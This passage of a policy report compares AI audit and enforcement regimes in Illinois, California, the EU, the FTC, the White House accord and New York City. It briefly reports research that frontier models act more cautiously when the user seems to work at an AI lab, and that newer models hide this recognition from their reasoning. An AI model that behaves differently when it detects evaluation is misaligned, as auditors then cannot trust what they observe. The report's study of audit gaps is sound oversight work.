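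Illinois requires annual independent audits of frontier developers. In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on what "qualified" and "independent" should mean.

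### What makes an outside assessment useful

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), covers US proposals from lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. They range from audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve AI systems before release. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect everyday harms and "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a company might use a narrow audit to defend itself in court against someone harmed by a part of its AI system that the auditor never examined.

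To guard against such misleading reports, Desai proposes that auditors disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and have independent experts review their work. Their reports should state who did the assessment, which safeguards the auditors examined and what they left out.

Even an accurate report achieves little if the company can ignore it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who previously led responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If an auditor finds that reviewers dismiss flags too quickly, for example, someone needs the power to make the company hire more reviewers or restrict the service.

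### Can auditors keep pace?

The case against relying on auditors is that AI changes faster than the methods for examining it. In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity, and reported that the models behaved differently. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor may not notice that a model is behaving unusually well.

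Krywko reports that Chiodo proposes sampling a model's work when the model does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors looking for misuse can pair these samples with seeded test cases.

Staffing is also a problem. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert in every role on the development team, because it cannot audit work it does not understand. His experience makes his view useful, though people who audit AI companies may benefit if the public comes to expect larger audits. His standard also seems too strict for some questions. An auditor doesn't need to know how to train a model to check whether anyone reviewed an alert, or whether a manager overruled a recommendation to call the police.

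Brundage and colleagues are more optimistic about the lower levels of assurance, where they think auditors could cover most frontier developers by recruiting academic researchers, working with large professional firms and automating routine checks. But they warn that if demand grows faster than the supply of skilled auditors, firms may cut corners and produce many poor audits.

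## How audits are enforced

An audit changes what a company does only if someone can require it, read the findings and impose consequences for a bad result. Lawmakers wrote most existing rules to prevent catastrophes, protect consumers or make large platforms safer. Only some of these rules require an outside auditor, and none is mainly meant to catch misuse as it happens.

| Regime | Who it covers | What it checks | How often | Who sees the result | What can follow a failure |
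|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and published documents | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | The state and the public, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 53 | The same developers | Similar documents, without an outside audit | Incident reports within 15 days | The public sees the framework; the state sees incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
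| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for hiring, policing and other listed uses | Performance and compliance in use | Throughout the system's life, by the provider itself | National authorities | Withdrawal; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of these models | Compliance and large-scale risks | When the European Commission decides | The Commission | Restriction or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
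| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Handling of risks to society and other duties | Yearly outside audit | Regulators and the public, with redactions | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Most US companies | Unfair or deceptive practices | When the agency opens an inquiry | The agency, and the public if it brings a case | Court orders and settlements |
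| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal controls on models | No fixed schedule | A committee of the company's board | Nothing specified |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and race | Yearly outside audit | The public, in summary | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House.

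The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, who must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the Act sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, so an auditor may still be lenient to keep the contract.

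Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may make them read the materials on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The lead auditor must sign a report that states whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

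The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and anything that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify its redactions. The Act gives officials no clear right to read a redacted passage, even if they suspect it hides an embarrassing finding.

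The Act covers very little misuse. It concerns *catastrophic risk*, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
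- evaded the control of its developer or user

The dating fraud would not qualify under the Act, because people ran it and took the money in small amounts. The Malian surveillance platform would not qualify either. In the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a human attacker killed eight people, so the Act would not have required OpenAI to report the attack or the account it had flagged.

When an incident qualifies, the company has 72 hours to report it to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. The Act ties the yearly audit to its section on frameworks and published documents, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would check that the company has a procedure for identifying incidents, but might not check whether it reported each one. Levi and colleagues, however, describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general.

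Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it would have paid for the audit. Bad publicity and the higher fine for a second violation also discourage companies from skipping audits.

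Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a broader move from self-reported compliance to verification. The rest of the Act closely follows laws in California and New York, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and it prevents Illinois cities from regulating frontier models themselves. Pritzker presented the law as a substitute for federal action and said that many in Washington are "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). If a federal law or rule requires equivalent audits and incident reports, companies could comply with that instead.

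### California: disclosure before verification

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but not to hire an auditor. If a company promises in its framework that trained staff will review every serious alert, no outsider has to confirm that they do.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, assesses SB 53 a year after it passed. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law tries to avoid both problems by producing evidence. Companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify what the companies say.

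The Carnegie report describes this as an important first step but says verification is unfinished. California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials also have to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports to prioritize. Detail matters for misuse because an official cannot check a framework that only promises "appropriate safeguards" against cyberattacks.

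One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves show that strict cooling-off rules would be hard to apply, though neither is evidence of bias.

### The European Union's two laws

The EU's AI Act relies more on providers' own checks than on outside audits. Providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance before sale. Article 72 then requires them to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. This is the closest of the rules compared here to continuous auditing. But the provider is checking its own product, and an employer that uses the product to discriminate may hold most of the records needed to detect it.

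Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to a national authority. They normally have 15 days, but 10 if someone has died and two if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that unlawfully rejected women could qualify even if nobody was injured. Both articles depend on the high-risk rules that lawmakers postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

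Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, examine the models directly and appoint independent experts to help. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. The Act sets no schedule for these examinations, so the Commission has to notice a reason to examine a model.

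The Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of the largest platforms. Its rules on independence go further than those in Illinois. Auditors must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and they cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. They check whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks such as illegal content and gender-based violence.

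If the auditor's opinion is anything less than positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. After a negative opinion, the Commission can fine the platform only if its own investigation first establishes a breach.

Grok posted large numbers of sexualised images on X within days. A yearly auditor could establish afterwards whether X had assessed the risk before it introduced the feature, but protecting the people in the photographs required someone to notice within hours and have the authority to switch the feature off.

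### The Federal Trade Commission

No US federal law requires AI audits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, instead uses its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry that began in the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

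This power could cover everyday misuse that the state laws leave out. If a company advertised strong protection against fraud while its own records showed that the protection rarely worked, the FTC could call that deceptive without proving a catastrophe. However, the agency usually steps in after something has gone wrong, and it must prove deception or unfairness in each case.

An FTC settlement can also create an audit requirement. To settle a privacy case in 2011, Facebook agreed to outside assessments every two years for 20 years. The assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017 found that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on its users through a third-party app. The assessments continued on schedule but did not bring the misuse to the FTC's attention. The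 FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord adds that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

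Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start and said the companies would do more. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

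Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The FTC's chairman therefore helps run a voluntary programme for companies that his own agency is investigating. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

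The task force and the six companies agreed the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, even if the audit has not started.

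The commitment to board oversight is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January. The same statement describes controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor who checked only these controls would look for models that misbehave on their own, and could ignore customers who defraud people using a model that works as instructed.

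Congress may replace the accord with binding rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported such a federal mandate.

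### What happened in New York City

The audit laws for frontier developers are too new to judge by results, but New York City has enforced an AI audit law since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

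The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

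For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. A company whose recruiters glance at every score before rejecting someone might conclude that the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. The compliance rate would be 90% if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did.

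Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results also had a reason to decide that they were exempt. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

The state comptroller's office reviewed the city's record in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the complaints hotline, three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The gap suggests that the department's checks were superficial, although the auditors' cases were not confirmed violations and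 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate.

Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, and are even less likely to know that the employer should have published an audit. Without that information they are unlikely to complain, so two complaints in two years is not evidence that applicants were content.

The city could have avoided much of this by making every large employer declare whether it uses hiring software and explain any exemption it claims. Inspectors could then check a random sample, and a false declaration would be an offence. Illinois has a similar rule for frontier developers, who must file disclosure statements from January 2027. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, which will make it easy to see who has not.

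Illinois lets companies choose much of what the auditor will check. Each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it can be fined for breaking its own framework. A company that promises to block 95% of some type of attack therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by promising only "reasonable measures". Illinois also depends heavily on developers to report their own incidents, although its law protects employees who report dangers and lets members of the public submit reports.

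### Yearly audits, daily misuse

Most of these laws require auditors or officials to check a company's safety practices at long intervals, so misuse can start and end between checks. For example, an auditor might confirm in March 2028 that an Illinois developer follows its framework. If criminals found a way around the developer's fraud filter in April, the Act would not require anyone to look for them, and the next yearly audit would not have to cover the fraud.

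The state laws deal more closely with what developers do internally. Illinois requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries could help expose some misuse by developers, but the developers write them.

The main argument for continuous checks is speed, because if an auditor discovers a fraud after 11 months, the victims have already lost their money. Large providers already run monitors, so a legal duty would partly formalise existing work. It would also stop companies from saving money by monitoring less than their competitors. Unlike an employer's bias audit, monitoring does not depend on a victim working out what happened.

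Opponents can point to the weakness of the available methods. CDT notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, and to predict how people will misuse a system in different settings. A law that prescribed a particular monitor could keep companies using it long after offenders had learned to evade it. Trump made this objection more broadly after signing the accord, saying that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them.

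Privacy is a more serious objection. A duty to detect misuse would push companies to read and keep more of their customers' conversations, and a government could later add peaceful protest to the list of things to detect. Heavy fines for missed cases would also encourage companies to ban customers on weaker evidence, so they would ban more innocent people.

These objections are stronger against a duty to catch all misuse than against a duty to test safeguards often. A law could require a provider to let an outside auditor run seeded test cases every month and to report how many its own staff handled correctly. This would expose a failing monitor within weeks, require no additional customer data and let the provider choose its monitor. The auditor would still need new test cases each month, and few people are qualified to write them.

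Monthly tests of a provider's safeguards would not reveal an employer that uses its own copy of a model to discriminate, or a police force that uses one to track critics. To find such misuse, a regulator needs the power to demand an organisation's decision records and the staff to request them before anyone complains.
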